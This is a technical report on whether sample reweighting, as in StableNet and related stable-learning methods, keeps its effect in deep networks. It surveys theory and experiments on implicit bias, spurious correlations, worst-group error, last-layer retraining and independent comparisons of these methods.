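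$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i) .$$

Every gradient step adds a combination of the $n$ training inputs to the parameters. The total change therefore has only $n$ unknown coefficients, and fitting all the labels imposes $n$ equations on them. These equations have one solution, and multiplying an equation by a weight doesn't change its solution. Any weights that let the training error reach zero therefore lead to the same parameters, even if the weights keep changing throughout training.

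Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They compared ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO, a method that keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. All three converged to the same parameters.

The theorems for other models and losses need stronger conditions. The table includes Wang, Chatterji and colleagues' result on polynomial losses, which is discussed below.

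| Source | Model and loss | Weights allowed | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Ye and Ruan | Linear, logistic or exponential | Fixed, positive | Same direction |
| Xu, Ye and Ruan | Scaling networks, vanishing penalty | Fixed, positive | Same smallest margin |
| Zhai and colleagues | Linear, squared | Changing, if training error reaches zero | Same parameters |
| Zhai and colleagues | Linear, logistic | Changing, if each settles at a positive value | Same direction |
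| Zhai and colleagues | Very wide network, squared | Changing, if each settles at a positive value | Nearly the same predictions |
| Wang, Chatterji and colleagues | Linear, polynomial tail | Fixed | Direction depends on the weights |

StableNet's weights may not settle during training, because an image's weight depends on the other images in its batch and on the random functions that StableNet uses to measure dependence. Only the result in the third row of the table allows such weights, and it applies to a linear model with squared loss, whereas StableNet trains a deep network with a classification loss. Zhai and colleagues explain that their proof for wide networks fails under logistic loss without a penalty because it approximates the network by a linear model, and this approximation breaks down as the parameters grow without limit. The very wide networks they study also differ from StableNet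 in that their features barely change during training.

Xu, Ye and Ruan conjecture that weights learned by a second model together with the classifier will converge to a constant on separable data, and the results of a small experiment were consistent with this. But both of their models minimise the classification loss, while StableNet chooses its weights to reduce dependence among features, so no theorem here proves that StableNet's weights stop working. The logarithmic shift is still a reason to expect their influence to weaken as margins grow. A direct test would be to keep training StableNet long after it fits every label and check whether it still outperforms plain ResNet-18.

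### Larger models and minority groups

If sample weights only lost their effect, a larger model would do no worse than it would with unweighted training. That can still be a serious loss if weighting had kept a smaller model from relying on a spurious correlation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using two image collections. In CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, the model must recognise blonde hair, which is correlated with gender. In Waterbirds, it must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear against a matching background.

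Sagawa et al. (2020) grouped examples by class and spurious attribute, gave each group the same total weight, and measured the highest error rate in any group (the worst-group error). On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Widening the network reduced the average error but raised the worst-group error to more than 60%. For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regressions on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, but at least 42.4% for every model large enough to fit all the labels.

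Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the samples that a model has to memorise. In one simulation of 3,000 points, 10% had a spurious attribute that disagreed with the label. The spurious features revealed the attribute almost perfectly, while the core features, which correspond to stable variables, revealed the label only noisily. A large model that relies on the spurious features has to memorise the 300 exceptions. One that relies on the core features has to memorise the 476 points, about 16% of the total, that the simulation's noise puts on the wrong side. Gradient descent favours solutions with small parameters, and memorising more points requires larger ones, so the model relies on the spurious features.

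Multiplying the loss of the 300 exceptions by nine doesn't change how many points the network must memorise, but removing samples from the majority does. A balanced subsample of the simulation has 150 points in each of the four groups. A network that relies on the spurious features must still memorise 300 points, but one that relies on the core features now has to memorise only about 95, which is why subsampling can work where weighting fails. Byrd and Lipton had also found that removing images from one class affected the final network, while weights meant to correct the imbalance did not.

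On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the images and trained a large network on them without weights. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network trained on all the images. Their average errors were about the same (11.1% and 11.3%). On the subsampled data, making the model larger lowered both errors.

They also proved that a sufficiently large linear model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, with or without weights, if the spurious attribute matches the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 samples and the core feature is noisy enough. A reweighted model without extra features for memorising samples has an error below one quarter. In their simulations, the failure depended on the data. Larger models did better on the worst group when the attribute matched the label only half the time, or when they replaced the spurious features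 with noise.

Subsampling in this form needs group labels, which stable learning is meant to do without. One could instead keep each sample with a probability proportional to its balancing weight. In the two-variable example, this keeps 20% of the data when the variables agree in 90% of samples, and 2% when they agree in 99%. The subsample has to stay the same throughout training, because drawing a new one for each epoch would bring the discarded samples back, and the network could eventually fit them all.

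### Stopping early and penalising large parameters

Since the weights act early in training, one response is to stop before their effect disappears. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common classes by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it improved on all three distinctions together and had learned them by about step 70. These results are for the training images.

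In a simplified model where each sample's features are free parameters and the loss is squared error, the time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to the corresponding singular value of the label matrix. This value measures how much of the variation in the labels the distinction accounts for. If common classes have $R$ times as many samples as rare ones, distinctions among common classes have singular values $\sqrt R$ times as large. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency cancel this factor, so the model learns both kinds of distinction at the same speed. The weighted and unweighted models eventually reach the same outputs.

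Deciding when to stop training is difficult. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues chose the point with the best accuracy on validation data weighted for a known target distribution. Stable learning has no known target. It could apply its own balancing weights to the validation samples, but errors in those weights would then affect both training and the stopping time.

An $L_2$ penalty has a similar effect because it keeps the margins from growing. In the one-input example, a penalty that held the slope at 5 would leave the boundary at −0.23 permanently. How far the weights move the boundary then depends on the penalty's strength, and Byrd and Lipton object that there is no principled way to choose this strength for a given set of weights.

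The penalty also has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network with squared loss gets its training error below $\epsilon$ despite the penalty, its predictions differ from those of an unpenalised, unweighted network by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the width grows. In their six-image test, the three methods converged to the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10, which kept the training error above zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for unweighted regression, where relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training data.

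### Changing the loss instead

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the usual loss. They replace it with one that falls more slowly, so that for large margins it behaves like $1/m^\alpha$ for some $\alpha>0$. A weight then gives

$$\frac{w}{m^\alpha} = \frac{1}{(m\,w^{-1/\alpha})^\alpha} .$$

The weight now rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so its effect persists as margins grow. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable data provably converges to the direction that minimises $\sum_i w_i/(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^\alpha$ among directions that classify every sample correctly. In the one-input example with $\alpha=1$ and a weight of 10, the boundary settles at −0.37 instead of returning to 0.

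Ordinary importance weights are too weak for this loss. In the same example, the ratio of the two final margins is the cube root of the weight, so a weight of 10 makes one margin only 2.2 times the other. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues analyse two high-dimensional clusters of points, one with $\tau$ times as many training samples as the other. They prove that weighting the smaller cluster by about $\tau^3$, instead of the usual $\tau$, lets the test error approach zero under conditions where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above one eighth. For stable learning, cubing the weights of 0.556 and 5 from the two-variable example would raise their ratio from 9 to 729.

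"Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?" tested a polynomial loss on networks trained until they fitted every label. One task was to distinguish cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training. The other used 2% of CelebA, in which the smallest group had 33 images. Over ten runs, weighting with the polynomial loss gave significantly higher test accuracy than weighting with cross-entropy on both tasks, by up to nine points. Raising the weights to a power increased accuracy further with the polynomial loss but made little difference with cross-entropy. When training was stopped early instead, the polynomial loss had a significant advantage only on cats and dogs.

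Zhai and colleagues repeated their six-image test for 10 million epochs with the logistic and polynomial losses. In theory, the weighted and unweighted logistic models should have converged to the same direction, but their directions were still about 0.06 apart when the loss became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero and training stopped. With the polynomial loss, the distance exceeded 0.22 and was still growing.

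Margin adjustment changes the network's outputs inside the loss so that small classes or groups get larger margins. Some versions add a constant to the output. The first equation in this section shows that subtracting $\ln w$ from a margin is the same as applying a weight of $w$, so the effect of an added constant fades in the same way. Versions that multiply the output by a constant change the final classifier. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues compared their loss with vector scaling, which combines both adjustments. Vector scaling was two points more accurate on cats and dogs after extensive tuning, and about as accurate on CelebA. These methods assign adjustments to known classes or groups, so using them for stable learning would require a way to turn each sample's balancing weight into a multiplier.

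### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Many networks now start from a pretrained model and train only briefly on the new task, so sample weights can still matter even when they would have little effect after much longer training. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle.

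Another option is to keep the pretrained features fixed and retrain only the last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting for this case in the underparameterised regime, where the model is too small to fit every label. Xu, Ye and Ruan's result for non-separable data implies that weights still affect a linear layer in this regime. Retraining only the last layer also brings deep stable learning closer to the linear theory, which assumes fixed features. However, a last layer with 512 inputs could still fit every label if there are only a few hundred training images.

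For large language models, *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) selects and weights fine-tuning samples by how well their gradients match a desired direction. Adding the weights made performance worse when the method used raw gradients, but better when it adjusted the gradients for the way the optimiser updates the model. These weights serve a different purpose from balancing weights, and the comparison doesn't test whether their effect would last if training continued until the model fitted every sample.

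## Strong spurious correlations and learned features, 2020 to 2026

Even where sample weights keep their effect, they can balance only the features the network has computed. The network may encode the dog and the water across several features, combine them in one, or represent the water accurately and the dog badly. The selection theorems of Xu and colleagues assume fixed features and cover none of these cases.

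### Independent features that hide a correlation

The following example, calculated for this report, shows how the choice of features can defeat the balancing loss. Let $S$ and $V$ be jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and suppose that the network's two features are

$$A = \frac{S+V}{\sqrt2}, \qquad B = \frac{S-V}{\sqrt2}.$$

Their covariance is $(\mathrm{Var}\,S - \mathrm{Var}\,V)/2 = 0$, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Equal weights therefore already minimise the balancing loss, even though $S$ and $V$ still have a correlation of 0.8.

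A better independence test wouldn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are fully independent, unlike the features in the earlier three-variable example, which were only pairwise independent. HSIC, random cosines and SRDO's classifier therefore have no dependence to detect. Equal weights and the weights that would make $S$ and $V$ independent both leave $A$ and $B$ independent, so both bring the loss to zero, and a penalty on uneven weights favours the equal ones.

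The problem also arises with non-Gaussian variables. For any two continuous variables $S$ and $V$, the percentile of $S$ among samples with the same $V$ is independent of $V$, and together with $V$ it determines $S$. A network with $V$ and this percentile as its features would also have a balancing loss of zero.

All of this is consistent with the theory. Both features belong to the minimal stable variable set because $S = (A+B)/\sqrt2$, so the theory gives no reason to drop either.

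The remaining correlation can do harm when the last layer is trained with a penalty on large parameters, as networks usually are. Without a penalty, linear regression on these Gaussian features gives $V$ a coefficient of zero even if the outcome is a nonlinear function of $S$, because $V$ is correlated with functions of $S$ only through its linear relation to $S$. Suppose instead that $Y=S$ and the regression on $A$ and $B$ has an $L_2$ penalty of 0.2. The penalty shrinks the coefficient of $B$ far more than that of $A$, because $B$ has a variance of only 0.2 and $A$ has a variance of 1.8. In terms of the original variables, the fitted model is $0.7S + 0.2V$.

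| Weights | Fitted model | Squared error, correlation 0.8 | Squared error, correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (balances $A$ and $B$) | $0.70S + 0.20V$ | 0.034 | 0.226 |
| Making $S$ and $V$ independent | $0.83S$ | 0.028 | 0.028 |

StableNet has some protection against this. It updates the network only on the classification loss, so training doesn't reward the network for mixing features to lower the balancing loss, but it doesn't reward keeping $S$ and $V$ apart either. Fan and colleagues make a related criticism, that StableNet concentrates on removing dependence and largely ignores how the network learns its features. They argue that balancing needs meaningful variables rather than mixtures.

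In their graph experiments, they tested their network with clustered features without weights, with weights that decorrelate every dimension, and with weights that decorrelate only whole clusters. Compared with no weights, decorrelating every dimension improved the results on four of the eight real datasets and worsened them on the other four. Decorrelating whole clusters improved seven and left the eighth unchanged. The largest gain was 3.4 points, on a dataset of toxic drugs, and many of the differences are smaller than the standard errors. The pattern still suggests that the choice of units to balance matters about as much as whether to balance at all.

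### Exceptions that a batch doesn't contain

Even if the network has separate features for $S$ and $V$, overlap requires both kinds of exception, such as dogs on land and cats in water.

StableNet chooses its weights one batch at a time, so each batch has to contain some of the exceptions. The next table, also calculated for this report, assumes two evenly split binary features and batches of 128.

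| Agreement of $S$ and $V$ | Average number of exceptions per batch | Batches missing at least one kind |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.8 | 0.3% |
| 95% | 6.4 | 8% |
| 99% | 1.3 | 78% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.6% |

At 99% agreement, most batches can't be balanced on their own. When a batch contains exactly one exception of each kind, each exception must carry a quarter of the total weight, 32 times the average. Half of the network's update then depends on two images, and if either has a wrong label or an odd camera angle, the network learns from that too.

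StableNet keeps a running average of features and weights from earlier batches, but this helps only partly. Choosing weights over the whole dataset would help more, but it would reduce the effective sample size, as described earlier.

### Digits on misleading backgrounds

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet under increasingly strong spurious correlations on MNIST-M, which places digits on photographic backgrounds. They divided 200 background photographs into ten subsets, one per digit class. In training, each class used only backgrounds from its own subset, and most of them came from a single photograph. For testing, they gave each class's subset, including its dominant photograph, to a different class. The test backgrounds are therefore misleading. For example, a patch of grass that a network has learned to associate with the digit 3 appears behind another digit.

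The dominant photograph's share of each class ranged from 50% to 95%, and an easy version used random backgrounds. The network was small and convolutional, with 16 features before its last layer. The table gives the percentage accuracy of all six methods, including M-ADA, which generates extra training images with an autoencoder.

| Dominant share | Plain network | StableNet | DG-MMLD | JiGen | M-ADA | RSC |
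|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | 96.93 | 97.35 | 96.89 | 97.18 | 95.92 | 96.94 |
| 50% | 93.76 | 95.33 | 94.61 | 94.97 | 94.45 | 93.43 |
| 60% | 91.93 | 93.49 | 92.59 | 92.99 | 92.29 | 89.44 |
| 70% | 88.13 | 91.24 | 89.72 | 90.64 | 88.87 | 85.78 |
| 80% | 81.48 | 87.04 | 88.44 | 78.97 | 85.89 | 81.68 |
| 90% | 68.43 | 75.69 | 69.13 | 68.79 | 70.32 | 69.15 |
| 95% | 66.11 | 75.46 | 71.39 | 69.34 | 67.08 | 65.12 |

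StableNet was the most accurate in every row except 80%, where DG-MMLD led by 1.4 points. Its advantage over the plain network grew from 0.4 points with random backgrounds to 9.4 points at 95%. StableNet still lost almost 22 points of accuracy between the first row and the last, so the weights reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The strongest setting may also have been weaker than 95%, because the main text gives the highest ratio of dominant to other backgrounds as 9.5:1, or about 90%.

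StableNet removed roughly a quarter of the plain network's errors whatever the strength of the correlation. It removed 25% at a dominant share of 50%, 30% at 80% and 28% at 95%, and the figure stayed between 19% and 30% throughout. StableNet's lead in percentage points grew mainly because the plain network made more errors as the correlation strengthened.

No theorem covers these gains. If the ten subsets are disjoint, as the description implies, then no training image shows a 3 on a background that belongs to another class. The overlap condition therefore fails even at a dominant share of 50%, and no weights could make digit and background independent. The weights can still give more influence to the rarer backgrounds within a class. This makes "3" harder to predict from a single background photograph and may push the network towards the digit's shape, which appears on all the class's backgrounds.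 That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The conditions were also favourable because the digit's shape almost completely determines the label, unlike in Lin and colleagues' noisy digits, and because sixteen features form only 120 pairs, compared with 130,816 in ResNet-18.

Fan and colleagues' synthetic graphs vary how strongly a star pattern correlates with a house, the pattern that decides the label, while keeping every combination of the two. A share $\mu$ of the graphs with a house receive a star. The remaining graphs receive a random extra pattern, which may also be a star. In the test set $\mu$ is 0.25, which under this procedure puts stars in about 44% of graphs with and without a house.

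| $\mu$ in training | GraphSAGE | With StableGNN | GCN | With StableGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 71.0 | 74.9 |
| 0.7 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| 0.8 | 65.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 74.5 |
| 0.9 | 65.2 | 70.4 | 69.7 | 76.4 |

GraphSAGE and GCN are two standard graph networks, and the figures are test accuracies in per cent. StableGNN improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 7 points. The gain showed no steady trend with $\mu$ for GraphSAGE and was largest for GCN at $\mu = 0.9$. The correlation is milder than the values of $\mu$ suggest. Even at 0.9, about 44% of the graphs without a house contain a star, so a rule based only on stars would be right about 74% of the time on evenly split training data. StableGNN also changes how the network builds its features, so the sample weights account for only part of the gain.

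### When the spurious feature comes first

Balancing can also fail because the network hasn't learned the stable feature well. In the extreme case, the representation contains only $V$. Balancing weights depend on the representation, so all samples with the same $V$ get the same weight on average, and reweighting can't change how often $V$ matches the label in those samples. If $V$ matches the label in 90% of the training data, the classifier will rely on it with any such weights. Weights based on the features leave $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged, which preserves the stable relation in the linear theory but preserves the spurious one here.

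In a more realistic case, the network learns the stable feature only partly. Suppose the label equals $S$ and $V$ matches it in 90% of the training data, but the network's feature for $S$ is right only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to $V$. By this report's calculation, after reweighting makes the two learned features independent, $V$ matches the label in 83% of the weighted data, while the feature for $S$ matches it in only 64%. A classifier trained on these data still follows $V$ whenever the two features disagree. With a perfect feature for $S$, the same procedure would have reduced $V$'s agreement with the label to 50%.

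Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied when networks learn core and spurious features. Their inputs are strings of $+1$ and $-1$. The label is a "core" function of some entries, and a "spurious" function of other entries matches the label with probability $\lambda$. Many of their experiments use parities, where the function is the product of $d$ entries. Knowing fewer than $d$ of these entries doesn't help predict the product, so parities become much harder to learn as $d$ grows. This lets Qiu and colleagues control difficulty (through $d$) and correlation (through $\lambda$) separately.

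Their analysis of a network with one hidden layer explains the order of learning. At the start of training, the part of the gradient that points towards a parity shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ for each extra entry in the product, where $n$ is the length of the string. A spurious parity of 4 entries therefore attracts the network long before a core parity of 10. Once the network has fitted the spurious parity as well as possible, it predicts the label with probability $\lambda$. Its error is then $1-\lambda$ on the samples where the two functions agree and $\lambda$ on the rest, which averages to

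$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Without a spurious feature, an untrained network would predict one half, with an average error of one half. The gradient left for the core feature is therefore only $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times as large as it would be without the spurious feature. This factor is 0.36 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.04 at $\lambda=0.99$.

This is also the formula for the effective share of the data after two binary features are balanced. Exact balancing weights would remove the slowdown, because the spurious feature would have no predictive value in the weighted data, but the same fraction would then limit the effective sample size. The weights can't remove the slowdown until the network has a usable core feature to balance against, which the slowdown itself delays.

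Qiu and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new samples and counted the epochs until it learned the core function. Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations both delayed learning. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. Spurious features nearly as complex as the core one also slowed learning. Yet even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly. With a limited dataset, slower learning was associated with worse final performance. Qiu and colleagues also note that a small network may never learn the core feature because the spurious one occupies its capacity.

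At high $\lambda$, the spurious feature stayed in the representation throughout training, even after the network learned the core feature. At a $\lambda$ of about 0.6, it gradually disappeared. The two features also occupied largely separate groups of hidden units. On image data, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer once to predict the core label and once to predict the spurious one, and found that few units had large weights in both. This is encouraging for stable learning, because the balancing loss requires separate units, which the rotated features lack. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their data keep core and spurious features completely separate, which real data might not. Their mathematical account of the later stages also assumes a network already split into two parts.

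### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on water may not have learned what a dog looks like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight in the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's Deep Feature Reweighting distinguishes the two cases. It keeps the rest of the trained network and replaces the last layer with one trained on held-out data in which every combination of class and spurious attribute is equally common. If the new classifier does well even on the group where its accuracy is lowest, the original network had already learned the stable features.

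Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested last-layer retraining on four image tasks and two text tasks. On Waterbirds, ordinary training (ERM) gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and Group DRO gave 90.6%. After the last layer was retrained on balanced data, the ERM network scored 91.1% and the Group DRO network scored 90%. No method designed to protect minority groups beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six tasks once both had retrained last layers.

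One of those methods weighted the loss using weights based on the true size of each group or class. Such weights should be better than weights inferred from features, so if they improve mainly the last layer, StableNet's weights probably do the same. That would strengthen the case for keeping the features fixed and applying balancing weights only to the last layer.

Retraining on balanced data, however, works for any rotation of the features, since a linear classifier can recombine $A$ and $B$ to recover $S$. The balancing loss can't recombine features in this way. Success in this test therefore shows that some combination of the features predicts the label well, but not that any single feature corresponds to $S$. The test also requires held-out data with labels for the spurious attribute, which are not available in stable learning.

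Much of the features' quality came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and, without training it on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer on balanced data. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. A larger pretrained network, ConvNext Large, reached 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor measure of feature learning, since the larger version of ImageNet includes many of the same birds. On CelebA, the best network not trained on the dataset's training images reached 88.3%, and the best one trained on them reached 92.2%.

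Networks that started from random parameters did much worse on Waterbirds and on a satellite-image task, and somewhat worse on CelebA. The reassuring result therefore applies mainly to pretrained networks, and the network StableNet used for NICO was not pretrained.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that training for longer made many of the weighted networks worse on minority groups, but hardly affected their accuracy once a new last layer was trained. Late in training, networks may rely more on spurious features without losing the stable ones. If so, the fading effect of sample weights described in the previous section may be largely a problem of the last layer, where it is easier to fix. On chest X-rays, however, a new last layer often failed to improve on the original.

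Qiu and colleagues also attributed the benefit to the last layer, where retraining reduced the weights on the spurious units relative to those on the core units. The improvement was greatest early in training, when the network had learned the core feature only weakly. A small amount of balanced data was enough to produce most of the improvement.

### Importance weights in a learned space

Stable learning still lacks a theory for weights on learned features, but importance weighting towards a known test distribution now has one. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, analyse a method that needs unlabelled samples from the test distribution. It has three stages:

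1. Train a representation $R(x)$ on labelled training data, rewarding statistical dependence between the representation and the label.
2. Train a classifier to tell training samples from test samples using only $R(x)$, and convert its output into the density ratio $p_{\text{test}}/p_{\text{train}}$ in that space.
3. With the representation and weights fixed, fit the predictor on separate labelled data, multiplying each sample's loss by its ratio.

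The main assumption is that the representation is sufficient, meaning that once $R(x)$ is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. The weight of a sample then becomes the average of the original weights over all inputs with the same representation. Suppose the test photos are darker than the training photos, but brightness doesn't help to identify the animal. Weights computed from the pixels would favour dark photos and waste data. Computing the weights from a sufficient representation that omits brightness would avoid this.

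Jiao and colleagues analyze a model with independent inputs. They prove that if the weights come from the original inputs, each irrelevant input whose distribution shifts multiplies the leading term of the excess risk by $1+\tau^2/3$, where $\tau$, between −1 and 1, measures the shift. Ten irrelevant inputs with $\tau=0.9$ would raise it about elevenfold. Weights from the learned representation avoid this increase. For neural networks, they prove that the error bound shrinks at a rate that depends on the dimension of the representation rather than the dimension of the input, provided the functions involved are equally smooth in both spaces.

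They also bound the damage from an insufficient representation. The bound then includes a term proportional to

$$b_R = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\bigl|P_{\text{train}}(Y=1 \mid R(X)) - P_{\text{test}}(Y=1 \mid R(X))\bigr| ,$$

which more data for the weights and the predictor don't reduce. If the representation contains only $V$, and $V$ matches the label in 90% of the training data and 10% of the test data, $b_R$ is 0.8 out of a possible 1. This is the representation that defeated the balancing weights, and seeing the test inputs doesn't rescue it.

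The theory also requires bounded density ratios and separate data for each stage. StableNet learns its features, weights and classifier together from the same images, so these proofs don't apply to it.

Jiao and colleagues compared four versions of the method on six datasets. The table gives accuracy on the test distribution, in per cent.

| Dataset | Weights from representation | Weights from raw inputs | No weights | Raw-input weights, no representation |
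|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (synthetic) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon (synthetic) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Weighting in the learned space gave the best results on every dataset, and on Moon, weights computed from the raw inputs gave worse results than no weights at all. But on Office-Caltech, the only image dataset, learning a representation raised accuracy by about 30 points, and weighting in that representation added only 2.3 more. The experiments also depart from the theory by raising the weights to a power of at most one to make them more even, which reduces variance but introduces bias.

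The latent-space method lost its lead over other methods when the networks were pretrained. When all the networks started from random parameters and trained on three of Office-Caltech's four sources, it reached 76.6% accuracy on the Amazon photos and 56.9% on the Caltech photos, while the best rivals reached 64.4% and 42.0%. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, it reached 85.9% and 76.9%, while ordinary training without sample weights reached 95.8% and 87.5%.

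## Outside comparisons and rival methods up to 2026

Most of the accuracies given so far for deep stable learning come from the teams that designed the methods and chose the data splits, networks and settings. StableNet's developers warn users of their code that results depend on careful tuning, and that "direct migration may lead to different results as ours". Independent tests are therefore more useful than usual, but there are few.

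### CNBB and StableNet in other hands

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2020) provide the clearest outside test of CNBB in *DecAug*. They ran CNBB's original code on NICO, with test contexts that never appeared in training. Their own method, also called DecAug, separates the features that predict the class from those that predict the context, then perturbs the context features during training. It needs a context label for every training image. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, some of which they took from earlier papers.

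| Method | Coloured digits | PACS | NICO animals | NICO vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| CNBB | not tested | not tested | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| JiGen | 11.9 | 80.5 | 85.0 | 79.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 66.9 | 75.9 | 59.2 | 62.0 |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 68.7 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 66.2 |
| DecAug | 69.6 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 80.1 |

CNBB beat ordinary training by 2.3 points on animals and 2.9 on vehicles, more than it gained in its developers' own tests. But JiGen, which doesn't need context labels either, gained 9.1 points on animals and 4.9 on vehicles.

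These figures have no error bars, and Bai and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they tuned the rival methods. DANN's accuracy on animals is 64.8% in their text but 75.6% in their table. They list ResNet-18 as their network for NICO, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't get CNBB to work on that network. Bai and colleagues trained for 500 epochs and Zhang and colleagues for 60, which may be part of the reason, but neither paper has enough detail to tell.

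Later papers add little new evidence. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), a thesis, reports the same CNBB accuracies to the second decimal place, so it probably copied them. *Out-of-distribution Generalization via Partial Feature Decorrelation* (2020) reran DWR on NICO but took its CNBB figures from the original paper.

Bai and colleagues also suggest that reweighting may work poorly in deep networks when the spurious correlation is strong, though they didn't test this. Their coloured digits have that kind of correlation, but they left CNBB out of that comparison.

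StableNet has had even less outside scrutiny. *NICO++* (2022), a larger successor to NICO, includes it as a baseline with ResNet-50, a deeper network than the original ResNet-18. StableNet averaged 78.8% and 80.2% in two sets of results, each over three runs, and *NICO++* counts it among the best current methods. But several of StableNet's developers also built *NICO++*, so this isn't an independent test. There seems to be no outside replication that tunes StableNet and its rivals with equal effort and reports how they were tuned.

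### How the choice of settings decides the winner

Results from domain generalisation, where models train on several environments and are tested on a new one, show why equal tuning matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compiled a decade of published results. On rotated digits, for example, the best reported average accuracy rose from 87.6% in 2015 to 97.2% in 2019. The paper also introduced DomainBed, a test bed that gave every algorithm the same network and the same search over settings. Under those conditions, well-tuned ERM did about as well as the specialised methods.

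They also compared ways of choosing the final model. One can pick the settings that do best on held-out data from the training environments, on an environment left out of training, or on data from the test environment. The last option is often called "oracle" selection, because nobody has such data when deploying a predictor in an unknown environment. It favours methods with an extra setting that controls how strongly they suppress unstable features, because the search can tune that setting to the test data.

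In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) show how large the effect can be. They gave handwritten digits two spurious features, a colour and a patch, and added label noise so that the best shape-based predictor is right 75% of the time. They compared ERM with EIIL and SCILL, their own method for inferring environments.

| Method | Test accuracy, settings chosen on training-like data | Test accuracy, settings chosen on test-like data |
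|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |

EIIL and SCILL both use the IRM penalty here. EIIL does no better than ERM under the first rule but beats it by nine points under the second.

StableNet's tunable settings include the learning rate for the sample weights, the number of weight updates per batch and the strength of the penalty on the weights. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3.0 and a penalty of 0.3 unless they noted otherwise, and ran most of the rival methods with settings from the original papers. StableNet's lead over the best rival was usually two to four points, so retuning every method could change the ranking.

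How well a method does against ERM also depends on the type of shift. In Bai and colleagues' table, IRM beats ERM by 50 points on the coloured digits but loses to it by 17 on NICO's animals, while JiGen loses to ERM on the digits and beats it on the animals. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the difference between two kinds of shift. In correlation shift, a familiar feature such as colour changes its relation to the label. In diversity shift, the test images have a style or background that training didn't include. *OoD-Bench* (2021) measured both kinds in a range of datasets and found that no algorithm consistently beat ERM on both. IRM's results were mixed even among datasets dominated by correlation shift. It beat ERM on coloured digits, scoring 60.2%, but fell below it on CelebA, scoring 85.4%.

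StableNet's published gains come mostly from PACS, VLCS and NICO, where new styles and contexts make up much of the shift. The theory of stable learning is about correlation shift, but MNIST-M is the only one of StableNet's image tests designed around strong correlation shift.

### What each rival needs to know

The rivals also differ in what they ask of the user, apart from the ordinary class labels.

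| Method | Extra information in training | Extra information at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, group balancing | The spurious attribute of each sample | None |
| IRM, REx | The environment of each sample | None |
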